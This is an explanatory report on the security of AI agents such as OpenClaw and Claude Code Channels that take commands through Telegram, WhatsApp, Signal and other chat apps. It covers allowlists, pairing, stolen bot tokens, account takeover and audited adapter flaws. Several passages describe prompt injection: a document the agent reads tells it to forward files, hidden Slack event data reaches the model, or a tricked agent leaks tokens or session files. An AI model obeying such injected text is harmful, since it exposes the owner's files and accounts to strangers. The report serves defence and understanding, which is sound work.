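# Controlling a computer through a messaging app: security and oversight of agents that take commands by chat

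## How a chat message becomes a command on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a web browser or an email account. Since late 2025, many people have run agents on their own computers and given them orders through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Signal or iMessage. The owner sends a message from a phone, and the agent does the work on the computer and replies in the same chat. A program called a bridge passes messages between the chat platform and the agent. OpenClaw, an open-source program, made this arrangement popular. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a narrower version, called Channels, for its programming agent, Claude Code.

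People like this because they don't have to learn a new app and can reach the computer from anywhere with a phone signal. But it also means that a chat account can be used to control the computer. Anyone who can get the bridge to accept a message can have the agent read files, run programs and send email in the owner's name, within whatever limits the owner has set.

### A short history

OpenClaw began as a way to send and receive WhatsApp messages from a program. Willison (2026) traced its names through the project's version history, starting with "Warelay", a WhatsApp relay, on 24 November 2025, followed by CLAWDIS and then Clawdbot. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) also dates the release to November 2025 but gives Clawdbot as the first name. Anthropic's lawyers asked for a change from Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, and the project became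 Moltbot in January 2026, then OpenClaw on 29 January. When he announced the new name, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, reported more than 100,000 stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) and two million visitors in a single week.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and said OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation and stay open source, according to Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger*. Other companies have since built products on the code. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists five, including Tencent's QClaw, which lets people control a computer through WeChat. OpenClaw 2.0 was released in September 2026 with changes to installation, memory, security and collaboration, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

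Claude Code Channels followed in March 2026, and Anthropic still labels it a research preview. It supports Telegram, Discord and iMessage. A channel pushes chat messages into a Claude Code session already running on the user's machine, so nothing arrives once the session closes. The user has to switch the feature on for each session. Companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans have to enable it before their staff can use it. OpenClaw, by contrast, runs permanently in the background and supports about twenty chat services.

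### One message, step by step

Suppose that the owner of an OpenClaw installation writes to it on Telegram: "find last month's invoice and email it to my accountant."

The phone passes the message to Telegram's servers, which attach the numeric ID of the account logged in on that phone. Telegram then holds the message until the owner's computer collects it. In OpenClaw's default mode, long polling, the computer requests new messages from Telegram, waits up to half a minute for a response and repeats the request. Because the computer makes only outgoing connections, the owner doesn't have to open the home network to the internet. The alternative is a webhook, a web address to which Telegram pushes each message. With a webhook, the software has to check a secret token on every request, because anybody could send a forged message to that address.

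On the computer, a part of the bridge called the channel adapter handles the message. Each platform has its own adapter. The one for Telegram converts the message into a common format and compares the sender's ID with an allowlist, the list of senders whose messages the bridge will pass on. If the ID is not on the list, the message normally stops here and never reaches the model. The adapter relies on the ID Telegram supplies and cannot independently check who is holding the phone. Suwansathit and colleagues, who read the code, found that the adapter also identifies which conversation the message belongs to and puts it in a queue.

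The message now reaches the gateway, the long-running program that holds the chat connections open, starts the agent and routes its tool calls. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each computer has one gateway, which by default accepts connections only from that computer. The gateway also keeps the transcripts there. Unless the owner changes a setting, direct messages from every platform go into one main session. This suits one person who moves between WhatsApp and Telegram, but it works much less well for two people, because the agent answers each of them with the other's conversation in its context.

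Next the gateway starts a run of the agent. The software gathers the agent's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the new message. Unless the owner runs a model locally, it sends them to the company that provides the model, so a second company receives the request and the contents of any file the agent reads. The model returns text and has no direct access to the computer. The text can include a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the first call might be a shell command that searches the documents folder for files from last month with "invoice" in the name.

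The software on the owner's computer then carries out the call with the owner's authority. Suwansathit and colleagues note that, outside a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what a program can touch), commands run directly on the machine with full access to its files and processes. The email goes out through whatever account the owner has connected, and if that is the owner's personal account, the accountant sees a message from the owner. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* confirms that commands outside a sandbox run without an approval prompt by default, and describes this as a deliberate choice for a computer with one trusted operator. Claude Code is stricter. When an action needs permission and nobody is at the terminal, the session pauses until someone answers, though a channel may forward the request to the chat.

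The search result goes back to the model, which generates the next instruction: open the file to check the date, then look up the accountant's address, attach the file, and send it. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer, which the gateway delivers to the Telegram chat where the request originated. The model doesn't choose where this reply goes, but it may have a separate tool for sending messages. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that an agent with this tool can by default write to other conversations and on other platforms.

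The owner's sentence named no file, email address or command, so the model supplied all three. This is very different from older ways of controlling a computer remotely. With SSH, the standard tool of system administrators, the user typically holds a private key, a long secret number stored on their own device. The device proves that it has the key by signing some data, and the remote computer checks the signature against a list of keys it accepts. It then runs commands exactly as the user types them, so if the wrong folder is deleted, it is because the user typed the wrong name. A chat bridge replaces the key with an ID that the platform confirms, and the exact command with a sentence that a model has to interpret.

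OpenClaw uses something close to the SSH method for its own phone and desktop apps. Each app has a device identity and must sign a new challenge every time it connects to the gateway. The same installation may require a cryptographic signature from the owner's laptop but only a Telegram ID from the owner's chat account, even though both can send commands to the same agent.

### A bot account or a linked device

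There are two ways to attach the gateway to a chat platform, and they give it very different access.

Telegram lets programs operate accounts called bots. To create one, the owner messages BotFather, Telegram's own bot for creating other bots, chooses a name and receives a bot token, a secret string that lets anyone who has it act as the bot. The owner then pastes the token into OpenClaw's or Claude Code's configuration. The bot appears in Telegram as a separate contact. It receives the messages people send it but cannot read the owner's other conversations. In groups, Telegram's privacy mode limits by default which messages the bot can see.

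For WhatsApp, OpenClaw's gateway instead joins an ordinary account as a linked device, the feature that lets people use WhatsApp in a browser. After the owner scans a QR code with their phone, the gateway holds a session on that account, with the account's access to messages. OpenClaw's *WhatsApp* describes a mode for people who link their personal number, in which the owner gives orders by messaging themselves and setup adds the owner's number to the allowlist. The agent doesn't answer friends who write to that number, but their messages still arrive on a session that the gateway controls.

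Linking a separate number used only by the agent avoids most of this. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* recommends separate phone numbers and accounts for most setups, so that the owner can revoke the agent's access without affecting their own. It also advises against giving an agent full autonomy over personal messages. Using a personal number is more convenient, however, because it doesn't require a second phone contract.

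### Pairing and the four policies for direct messages

An allowlist's security depends on the identifiers it uses. A Telegram account has a display name, a username such as @maria and a numeric ID. The holder can change the display name and username, and another person can take a username that its holder gives up, but the numeric ID stays with the account. OpenClaw's setup therefore asks for numeric IDs only, and OpenClaw's *Telegram access control* explains how to convert usernames that older installations may still have on their lists. GitLab lists an advisory, a published notice of a security flaw, for an OpenClaw version that could match a sender by username. On WhatsApp, the allowlist holds phone numbers.

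Few people know their Telegram ID, so most bridges fill the list by pairing. It goes like this, according to OpenClaw's *Pairing*:

1. Someone who is not on the list writes to the bot.
2. The bridge sets the message aside unprocessed and replies with an eight-character code, which expires after an hour. It keeps at most three requests open per account.
3. The owner, at the computer, opens the list of requests, checks the sender's ID and approves the code.
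4. The bridge stores the ID in a database on the computer, and from then on the agent acts on that sender's direct messages.

The code mainly identifies a request for the owner to review. A stranger who writes to the bot also receives a valid code, but it does nothing until the owner approves it. Security therefore depends on the owner's attention at the third step, and the obvious attack is to persuade the owner to approve the wrong request. After approval, the bridge checks only the ID on each new message, so a person who picks up the owner's unlocked phone can give orders as the owner.

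If the installation has no administrator yet and the owner approves the first pairing code on the command line, OpenClaw also makes that sender the "command owner", who may update the software, restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve commands. In the web interface, the owner assigns this role by ticking a separate box. Later approvals give access only to direct messages, since groups have their own lists of allowed senders.

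Pairing is the default among four policies that OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* sets out for direct messages:

| Policy | What happens when a stranger writes to the bot |
|---|---|
| Pairing | The bot replies with a code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender |
| Allowlist | The bridge blocks the message and sends no code |
| Open | The agent acts on the message, as long as the allowlist contains an asterisk, which stands for everyone |
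| Disabled | The bridge ignores all direct messages, whoever sends them |

For a bot with one owner, OpenClaw's developers recommend the allowlist policy with the owner's numeric ID written into the configuration. Turning on the open policy requires two deliberate settings, a sensible precaution because on Telegram it lets any account that finds or guesses the bot's username give it commands. Pairing is the default except on a few workplace chat services, such as ClickClack, where OpenClaw admits every member of the workspace from the start. Claude Code Channels also uses pairing for Telegram and Discord. Anthropic instructs users to lock the allowlist after pairing so that the bot silently drops messages from everyone else.

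### Who sent it, what they may do, and whose words they are

Security engineers distinguish between authentication, which establishes who sent a request, and authorisation, which determines what that sender may do. An agent adds another problem because it also acts on text that neither the sender nor the owner wrote.

A chat bridge authenticates a sender by accepting the sender ID that the messaging platform reports. The ID identifies only an account, so anyone who takes over that account, for example by stealing a phone or hijacking a login, can also send commands to the computer.

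In OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent can use all the authority the owner has given its tools. If the owner pairs a colleague so that she can ask about the calendar, the default settings also let her ask for the contents of the tax folder, and only the model's judgement can stop the agent from sending them. The owner can restrict tools for particular senders on Telegram, and the command owner's powers remain separate. The developers say that much of what goes wrong is that "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They say that one gateway is for one person or for a team whose members trust each other, and that people who don't trust each other should have separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

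Even when the owner is the only person on the list, the agent may follow someone else's words. In the invoice example, the owner is entitled to make the request, but the agent opens several documents to find the right file, and one of them may contain a command to forward the whole folder to another address. The model receives that text alongside the owner's request and may treat it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. The sender check can't catch it because the check covers the owner's message, and the injected command is in a file.

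A chat message can also quote or forward text from someone who is not on the allowlist. In a WhatsApp group, the bridge keeps up to 50 earlier messages by default and gives them to the model as background when somebody addresses the bot. OpenClaw has separate settings for who can trigger the agent and what text the model sees, and by default it restricts only who can trigger the agent. According to its documentation of message handling, OpenClaw marks quoted, forwarded and earlier messages as untrusted, but this label is just more text in the model's input and helps only to the extent that the model takes it into account. The developers advise deciding first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and assuming throughout that someone can manipulate the model.

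## What the messaging platform can read, change and block: protocols and documentation

The platform supplies the sender ID that the bridge checks and carries the text of every command and reply. On Telegram, the company can therefore read the owner's commands and could write new ones in the owner's name. Signal's encryption is designed to prevent both, although the company that provides the model still reads the commands. The platforms' documents and one set of laboratory tests show what is possible on these routes, but they contain no figures on how often anyone has stolen a bot token or forged a command, so an owner can't use them to judge which danger is most likely.

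### What Telegram can do with a command

According to Telegram's *FAQ for the Technically Inclined*, ordinary "cloud chats" are encrypted between each device and Telegram's servers. Only secret chats and calls are end-to-end encrypted, so the servers cannot decrypt them. Conversations with bots are cloud chats. Telegram's *Apple Privacy Labels Explained* gives a bot's receipt for a purchase as an example of a message that Telegram stores and displays on all of the user's devices.

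Telegram encrypts the messages it stores and keeps the keys in data centres in other jurisdictions, so that a local engineer or a burglar can't read them. The company as a whole still has both the messages and the keys, and it needs the readable text to run bots. The Bot API, the interface through which programs operate bot accounts, delivers each message to the gateway as a structured text record over HTTPS, the encryption that websites use. HTTPS stops the operator of a café's Wi-Fi from reading the command, but Telegram can still read it because it creates the record.

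One field in that record names the sender. Telegram fills it in, and the record includes no signature from the owner's phone that the gateway could check. Telegram's Bot API manual describes a case in which the field is deliberately wrong. When somebody posts on behalf of a group or channel, Telegram enters a "fake sender user" to keep older software working and puts the real origin in another field. This convention is harmless, but it shows that the gateway relies on Telegram to identify the sender correctly. Telegram, or someone who had broken into its servers, could change the recipient in "email the invoice to my accountant" or invent a command, and the gateway could not detect it. Telegram would have a lot to lose by doing this, and its documents give no reason to think that it has.

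Telegram keeps the chat history on its servers so that the owner can read it on any device. Messages that the gateway has not yet collected also wait in a queue for up to 24 hours. If the owner's computer is off all weekend, it will not receive a command sent on Friday evening. But a command sent late at night may still be in the queue when the computer starts the next morning. Unless the bridge discards old messages, the agent will then carry it out, even if the owner has changed their mind.

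Owners can run their own copy of the Bot API server, since Telegram publishes its code. This raises the file size limits, but messages still pass through Telegram's servers because the conversation is still a cloud chat. Telegram's main server code is closed. IEEE Spectrum's *The Trouble With Telegram* points out that outsiders therefore can't tell how the company manages metadata, the record of who wrote to whom and when.

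The table below shows the path of one command sent to a Telegram bot, assuming the gateway polls for messages and the owner uses a model run by an outside company.

| Who | Can read it | Could alter or forge it | Keeps a copy | Can cut the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Yes | Yes, both the text and the sender ID | Yes, in the chat history | Yes, by closing the bot or the account |
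| Someone with the bot token | Yes, if it is new or still in the queue | Can't send commands as the owner, but can send replies as the agent | Whatever they collect | Yes, by diverting or emptying the queue |
| Someone in the owner's Telegram account | Yes, along with the earlier conversation | Yes, as the owner | Whatever they save | Yes, by replacing the token or deleting the bot |
| The software on the owner's computer | Yes | Yes, before the text reaches the model | Yes, in the gateway's transcripts | Yes |
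| The model provider | Yes, along with files the agent reads | Can't alter the chat message, but its model writes the tool calls | Depends on the provider's terms | Yes, by refusing requests |

The model provider is at the end of the path, but it could change what the computer does without changing the owner's message, because the computer acts on the model's output.

### How the other platforms differ

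Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption for ordinary messages. *Threat Models over Space and Time* (Das Chowdhury, Sameen and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Each installation creates a long-term identity key with a public half and a private half, and uses the private half to sign a supply of short-lived keys. The sender's device encrypts each message with one of the recipient's short-lived keys. The company's server passes on the public halves and never has the private ones, so it can't read a command or produce one that the recipient's device would accept as the owner's. The company can still fail to deliver the message or close the account. IEEE Spectrum notes that end-to-end encryption in general leaves the time and recipient of a message visible.

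Anyone can inspect Signal's code, but WhatsApp's is closed, so WhatsApp users rely more on the company's own description of its product.

A bridge to either service can join as a linked device. The phone and the computer authenticate each other, and the phone then registers the computer with the company's server as a trusted device. The computer then has its own keys and can send and receive messages without the phone. This setup has no bot token to steal, but the computer stores the keys to an ordinary account.

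When someone reinstalls Signal, their identity key changes and Signal notifies their contacts, who can check the new key by some other means. This is a useful warning to a human contact that a stranger may have taken over the account. Nobody watches the chat on a gateway's side, so the warning helps there only if the gateway refuses commands after a key change until the owner confirms the new key at the computer.

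On iMessage, Anthropic's bridge is designed for people who text themselves. Those messages skip the sender check automatically, and the owner adds other contacts by phone number or email address. This is convenient, but it lets any device that can send messages from the owner's account command the agent, and that may well include an old, unused tablet or a family computer.

Anthropic's Discord bridge, like its Telegram bridge, checks account IDs, so someone who breaks into the owner's Discord account could give the agent commands. How long Discord or Slack keeps the text of a command, and whether an employer that runs a Slack workspace can read it, depends on those companies' terms and the workspace's settings. Owners should check these, not just the bridge's documentation, before they send anything confidential. It is safer to assume that a messaging company can read bot traffic unless the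 company states that the traffic is end-to-end encrypted.

### Where end-to-end encryption stops

WhatsApp defines end-to-end encryption as preventing anyone from reading content between a device the sender controls and a device the recipient controls. In a chat with an agent, the recipient's device is the computer running the gateway, so the protection ends there. The gateway decrypts the command, and the model provider then receives it along with whatever files the agent opens.

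Moving from Telegram to Signal therefore removes one company from those that can read the owner's commands, which is worthwhile for an owner who doesn't want Telegram to keep a history of them. The model provider still receives the same text, and usually much more. Only an owner who also runs the model at home can keep the commands from every outside company, and even then the agent's emails and web searches leave the home network.

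Telegram lets users connect a bot to their own account, in what it calls Secretary Mode, so that the bot can process incoming messages and answer on their behalf. Telegram's terms for bot developers forbid passing the contents to third parties, including outside APIs, without the user's authorisation, and a hosted model is a third party. The owner of a personal agent can authorise this, but a friend who writes to the owner may not know that an AI company receives the message.

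### A stolen bot token

An intruder who compromises the chat may be able to read commands, pose as the agent to deceive the owner, or pose as the owner to command the computer, depending on how they got in. Posing as the owner is by far the most serious, and a stolen bot token doesn't normally allow it.

Claude Code's Telegram plugin saves the bot token in a settings file in the owner's home folder. Malware running under the owner's login could probably read that file, and so could the agent if someone tricked it into doing so.

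A thief who has the token can request the bot's waiting messages from Telegram. The Bot API returns up to 100 messages at a time and keeps them in the queue until a program confirms receipt. If the thief confirms a command before the gateway has collected it, the gateway never receives it. The thief can also set up a webhook that sends new messages to their own server. Telegram doesn't allow polling while a webhook is active, so the gateway's polling would stop working. The owner would probably notice, because the agent would stop responding to commands.

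The thief can also write to the owner as the bot. The owner sees a message in the usual chat saying that the invoice has gone out or that the agent needs a password to continue. With Claude Code, the owner can check at the terminal, which shows a tool call and a confirmation for each reply the agent sends, but not the reply's text. If a Telegram message has no matching call, the agent didn't send it. An owner who is out with only a phone can't make this check.

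A thief can't use the token to send commands to a gateway that polls, because any message sent with it comes from the bot, not the owner. With a webhook, whether the thief can send commands depends on how the bridge recognises genuine requests. Telegram's *Bots FAQ* recommends a secret web address and gives one containing the bot token as an example, on the grounds that nobody else knows the token. A thief with the token could use that address to send the gateway a forged record with the owner's ID in the sender field. It is safer to check the separate secret token that Telegram can include with every request.

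A stolen token does more damage in Secretary Mode because it also gives the thief access to the chats the owner has opened to the bot. If the bot has permission to reply, the thief can answer the owner's contacts in the owner's name. The owner can limit the damage beforehand by choosing which chats the bot may access.

If a token is stolen, the owner can ask BotFather for a new one and put it in the bridge's settings. Until then, under Telegram's terms, the owner is responsible for whatever the thief does with the bot, regardless of how the thief got the token.

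### A takeover of the owner's account

Someone who breaks into the owner's chat account passes the sender check. On Telegram, the intruder can also read the earlier conversation with the agent, which shows what the agent can reach and how the owner usually phrases requests. If the bridge forwards permission requests to the chat, the intruder can approve them. If the account belongs to OpenClaw's "command owner", the intruder can also change the gateway's configuration.

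The owner usually created the bot from the same account, so the intruder can also ask BotFather for the token and pose as the agent. According to Telegram's guide to bot features, the account holder can delete the bot or transfer it permanently to another user. Owners can separate these powers by creating the bot from one account and giving orders from another, but they then have a second account to keep secure.

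An intruder can get into the account in several ways. Telegram links each account to a phone number, and Das Chowdhury and colleagues needed text messages to register the accounts for their tests of messaging apps. An intruder can therefore try a SIM swap, persuading the phone company to move the owner's number to another SIM card so that the owner's texts, including login codes, go to the intruder. An owner who sets Telegram's additional password doesn't depend on the phone company alone, but the password does not help if the intruder copies a session that is already logged in.

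The chat history may not show what happened. Telegram lets people edit messages after sending them, so an intruder could send a command, wait for the agent to act and then change the text to something innocent. The transcript on the owner's computer is a better record, unless the intruder also told the agent to alter it.

An owner who discovers that someone has taken over their chat account should go to the computer first, if they can. Stopping the gateway or removing the account's ID from the allowlist ends the intruder's control immediately, whereas recovering the account can take time and may involve the phone company.

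### A linked device that nobody notices

Das Chowdhury and colleagues tested what someone can do after a short time alone with a computer that has a messaging app on it. They installed desktop versions of six apps on a MacBook, copied each app's data folder to another MacBook and started the copy there. With the copies of Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram, they could send and receive messages as the victim, and the victim's contacts couldn't tell the difference.

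Signal did worst. Its desktop app encrypted stored messages but kept the key in a readable file in the same folder. The copy contained all the old messages and could decrypt new ones as they came in. An alert victim might have noticed delays or missing messages while both computers were online, but the researchers saw no obvious conflict. When they unlinked the victim's computer from the phone, the copy stopped working. They then used the exposed key to extract the phone's own login details, entered these into the copy and got it working again.

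WhatsApp limited the damage somewhat. It didn't leave the key in a readable file, it alerted the phone to new linked devices, and it made every link expire. Telegram offered automatic logout, and its secret chats did not carry over to the copy. On Viber, the copy closed as soon as it started, because the phone has to pass its identity key to each new device. Wickr Me also resisted copying. On Element, the copy revealed whom the victim had written to and when, but not what they had said. Designers can therefore prevent this kind of copying, but people then have to use their phone to authorise devices more often.

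The tests date from 2023 or earlier, and the companies may have fixed some of these weaknesses since. The researchers tested the official desktop apps, not bridges. But a gateway that joins WhatsApp as a linked device also has to store its session on the computer, where the agent can read files. An attacker who gets the agent to send out the session files may not need physical access to the computer.

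The intruder's access depends on whose account the device belongs to. If the agent has its own number, a copy of the gateway's session lets the intruder read the owner's commands and pose as the agent, much like a stolen bot token. If the gateway is linked to the owner's personal number, the intruder can read every message that reaches the account and write to the owner's friends. The intruder can also message the agent from the owner's number, which is how owners give orders in this mode. This is a strong reason to give the agent a separate number.

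An intruder can also link a new device, for example by borrowing an unlocked phone for a minute or finding an exposed link for a Signal account. This has the same effect as taking over the account, except that the owner isn't locked out and may not notice for months. Checking the phone's list of linked devices from time to time is tedious but effective against this, though it may not reveal a copy, which uses the identity of a device the owner already trusts.

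### What the owner gains from the platform

The main advantage of going through a platform is that a gateway can poll for messages without accepting connections from the internet, whereas a Telegram webhook needs a public address, a certificate and one of four permitted ports. If an owner puts the gateway's own control page on the internet, automated scanners can find it and continually try passwords or known flaws. With polling, strangers can only send Telegram messages to the bot, and the allowlist discards these. But polling doesn't close ports that something else has opened. OpenClaw's container images, which package the program to run separately from the rest of the system, accept connections from the network by default and need a login set up.

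The owner also gets a login system that a large company maintains. The platforms handle passwords, send alerts about new devices, and let the owner use another device to log out a lost phone. Few people would build this for a home computer, and those who tried might well make mistakes that Telegram's engineers have already fixed.

Whether the trade is good depends on the attacker. A polling bridge with a locked allowlist is safer against strangers who search the internet for exposed machines than most things an amateur would set up instead. A private key stored on the owner's phone would protect much better against the platform itself, or against someone who can get into the chat account. Most owners probably have more to fear from the strangers, but someone leaving an abusive partner, or a journalist with a hostile government, may not.

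### Bans, outages and WhatsApp's rule on chatbots

Telegram may also close a bot, its developer's account or both if it decides "in its sole discretion" that the bot has broken the rules. Its terms count anyone who runs a bot as a developer, even if the bot serves only one person. One rule requires bots to behave "in a reasonably predictable manner at all times", which Telegram explains as using their privileges only for the purpose for which they received them. A language model with shell access could break that rule without its owner meaning it to. Telegram may also change who can use bots, and where, without notice or explanation. For now, the company welcomes AI agents and advertises itself as the only platform where all models can compete freely.

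Meta, which owns WhatsApp, took the opposite position. On 15 October 2025, it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service, the paid interface through which companies write to their customers. The new terms barred AI providers from the service if AI was the main thing they offered to users, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. Companies that mainly offered something else could still use AI, for example to answer customers' questions. Meta's own assistant remained in the app.

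Turkey's competition authority ordered Meta to let rival assistants back in and opened a full investigation. In the European Union, Meta offered its rivals access for a fee that Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, considered too high for them to sustain. On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore access while its own investigation continues (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had five days to comply and faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it doesn't (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. The Commission's full decision, since published, requires Meta to restore the earlier conditions, including free service messages, for up to three years while the investigation continues,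 according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

This dispute has limited bearing on OpenClaw users, because Meta's rule and the Commission's order both concern the business service, whereas OpenClaw joins an ordinary WhatsApp account as a linked device. Neither the rule's ban nor the order's protection applies to that setup. Someone who moved a personal agent to the business service would fall under the rule wherever no regulator has suspended it, because AI would be the main thing the account offered. The episode also shows how quickly a platform can change its policy. According to Mondaq, Meta had earlier encouraged AI services on WhatsApp and given some providers technical help.

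A ban or an outage cuts off the owner, but it doesn't necessarily stop the agent. If Telegram fails during a long task, the gateway can keep running tools and sending requests to the model, and the owner can't use the chat to stop it. An owner who gives an agent tasks that could do damage therefore needs another way to reach the computer, such as OpenClaw's own phone app or an SSH connection, and should test it before it's needed.

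## How sender checks fail: vulnerability records and audits

A stranger can command the agent without breaking into the owner's chat account if the bridge misidentifies the stranger as the owner. OpenClaw's channel adapters repeatedly had this flaw in the project's early months. Some compared the allowlist with names that senders could change, and others accepted webhook requests without checking who had sent them. Most of the evidence comes from advisories and the code changes that fixed the flaws, which describe the flaws quite precisely but include very little about whether anyone exploited them.

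### The 470 OpenClaw advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University collected 470 OpenClaw advisories dated from 31 January to 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories by attack surface, the part of the system where an attacker could get in, and marked which of six attack stages each surface would be useful for. An attacker would use the channel adapters in the first two stages, to get a message into the system and to put misleading text in front of the model. The later stages, such as stealing credentials or gaining more privileges, happen in other parts of the software.

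The study gives two counts, one from February 2026 and one from April:

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox container | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills (add-on instructions) | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
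| Text given to the model | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model provider, messages between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The channel adapters gained 84 advisories between the two counts, more than any other part, but the researchers closely read only the 35 adapter advisories from February. Of these, 13 concern allowlists that let the wrong person through, 10 webhooks that accepted requests without proper verification, and 12 adapters that leaked credentials or passed injected content to the agent. The researchers classified the other 84 as adapter flaws but didn't break them down.

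Suwansathit and colleagues nevertheless trace all 119 to "a single recurring root cause", the use of changeable names to decide whom to trust. But in their own breakdown, only 13 of the 35 advisories they examined (37%) fit that description. Their list of 15 affected platforms also omits Google Chat, which appears among their allowlist cases. Their findings on individual flaws are more reliable than these totals because they are based on the code before and after each fix.

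### A display name on Nextcloud Talk

Nextcloud Talk is the chat service in Nextcloud, a program that organisations run on their own servers to share files. Every user has an ID, which stays the same, and a display name, which they can change without special permission. OpenClaw's adapter accepted either one. Suppose that the owner wanted to give access to a colleague whose ID was "alice":

1. The owner added "alice" to the allowlist.
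2. Another user changed their display name to "alice" and wrote to the agent.
3. The adapter looked for that user's ID on the list and didn't find it.
4. It then looked for the display name, found "alice" and passed the message on.

In simplified form, the rule changed as follows:

```
Before the fix
  If the allowlist contains the sender's ID, accept.
  If the allowlist contains the sender's display name, accept.
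  Otherwise, reject.

After the fix
  If the allowlist contains the sender's ID, accept.
  Otherwise, reject.
```

The owner in this example listed the correct ID, "Alice", but the adapter checked both IDs and display names against the same list, so an entry meant as an ID could also match a display name. Pairing might not have helped, since it also puts the person's ID on the list.

The fix removed the display name from the check. The developers also removed "name" from the kinds of match the code allows, so the programming tools would report an error before the program ran if another part of it still relied on matching by name.

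### A username on Telegram

The Telegram adapter had nearly the same flaw. It checked the allowlist for the sender's numeric ID and, if that failed, for the sender's username. If an owner had listed @alice and Alice later gave up that username, a stranger who registered it could command the agent, even though nothing on the owner's computer had changed. The corrected rule accepts only the numeric ID.

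This flaw was probably harder to exploit than the one on Nextcloud Talk. It affected only owners who had listed a username, and an attacker couldn't take the name until its holder gave it up. On Nextcloud Talk, any user could change their display name in a moment, and even an owner who had listed a correct ID was exposed.

OpenClaw's developers had tested the Telegram behaviour. Their automated tests run part of the code and compare the result with what the developers expect. In one test, a person listed by username wrote in a group. The developers expected the agent to receive the message once, and the test passed. When they fixed the flaw, they kept the test but changed "allows" to "blocks" in its title and the expected number of messages from one to zero.

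The original test passed because the adapter worked as its developers intended, letting owners type a readable name instead of looking up a long number. Nextcloud Talk's tests also confirmed that matching by name worked. More tests of the intended use would have made the feature look more reliable without exposing the Telegram flaw. Finding that flaw would have required a test in which a second account takes over the listed username and the adapter has to reject it.

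Removing username matching could also have locked out people whom owners had listed by username, so OpenClaw added a repair command that looks up each listed username's numeric ID through Telegram and writes it into the configuration. If a username had already passed to someone else, the command would presumably record the new holder's ID. An owner with an old list should check the converted IDs with the people concerned.

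Suwansathit and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in the adapters for several platforms, including Google Chat, Discord, Matrix, iMessage and Feishu (a workplace chat service). Each platform supplied a permanent ID that the adapter could have used. After the allowlist is fixed, someone can still use a false display name to mislead the model, but they first have to get a message past the check.

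### Webhooks that accepted unsigned requests

An allowlist can also contain the right ID and still fail if someone forges a webhook request with that ID in the sender field. Many platforms sign their requests to prevent this. The platform and the bridge share a secret, and the platform combines it with the contents of each request to calculate a code, usually with a function called HMAC-SHA256:

```
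code = HMAC-SHA256(secret, request)
```

The platform sends the request and the code but not the secret. The bridge recalculates the code with its own copy of the secret and accepts the request only if the two match. Someone without the secret can't produce a matching code, and changing even one character of the request changes the code completely. This protects more than the fixed secret token that Telegram can send with a webhook, because that token shows that the sender knows it but isn't tied to the contents of the message.

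Ten of the February advisories concern adapters that left out this check or allowed exceptions to it. The affected platforms include Slack, Discord, Matrix, and two companies that connect software to the telephone network, Telnyx and Twilio. Endor Labs, a security company, publicised the Telnyx and Twilio flaws in February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* rates the severity of the missing check on Telnyx requests at 7.5 out of 10 and the Twilio bypass at 6.5.

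The Twilio flaw involved an exception for requests that seemed to come from the owner's computer. Programs on the same computer can exchange data through an internal "loopback" address, which outsiders can't reach directly. Developers often relax security checks for this address to make testing easier.

The exception becomes dangerous when the owner runs a reverse proxy on the same computer as the bridge. A reverse proxy receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program, so every request it passes to the bridge seems to come from that computer, and the exception applies to requests from anywhere on the internet. Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026) describes the same problem in OpenClaw's gateway, which automatically trusted local connections and so could trust outside traffic when it was behind a badly configured proxy.

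OpenClaw's documentation had described the Twilio exception as "less secure", so the developers knew it was a compromise. The fix removed the exception. Owners whose adapters poll for messages weren't exposed to this kind of forgery.

The remaining 12 adapter advisories concern what happens after a message has passed these checks, or credentials that the adapter failed to protect. The Telegram adapter, for example, wrote bot tokens into its detailed logs, so an owner who posted a log while asking for help would have given the token away. The Slack adapter passed event data to the agent without cleaning it, so instructions hidden in that data could reach the model through a genuine request.

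### Did separate adapters cause the repetition?

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the flaws recurred because developers wrote each adapter separately, following its platform's conventions, with no shared code for checking identities or webhook signatures. They say a shared identity check would have prevented all 13 allowlist flaws.

The argument is fairly convincing for webhooks. The Telnyx adapter had no signature check, the Twilio adapter's check had an exception, and the Telegram adapter skipped its check when it shouldn't have. If every adapter had needed to reject the same set of forged requests before release, the developers would probably have found all three flaws.

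This argument is less convincing for the allowlists. Some shared code already existed. By the study's own description, OpenClaw's adapters check senders against allowlists in a common file, although the Telegram and Nextcloud Talk adapters also had their own matching functions. More importantly, the developers accepted names on purpose, for convenience, so a single function for all platforms might have accepted names everywhere.

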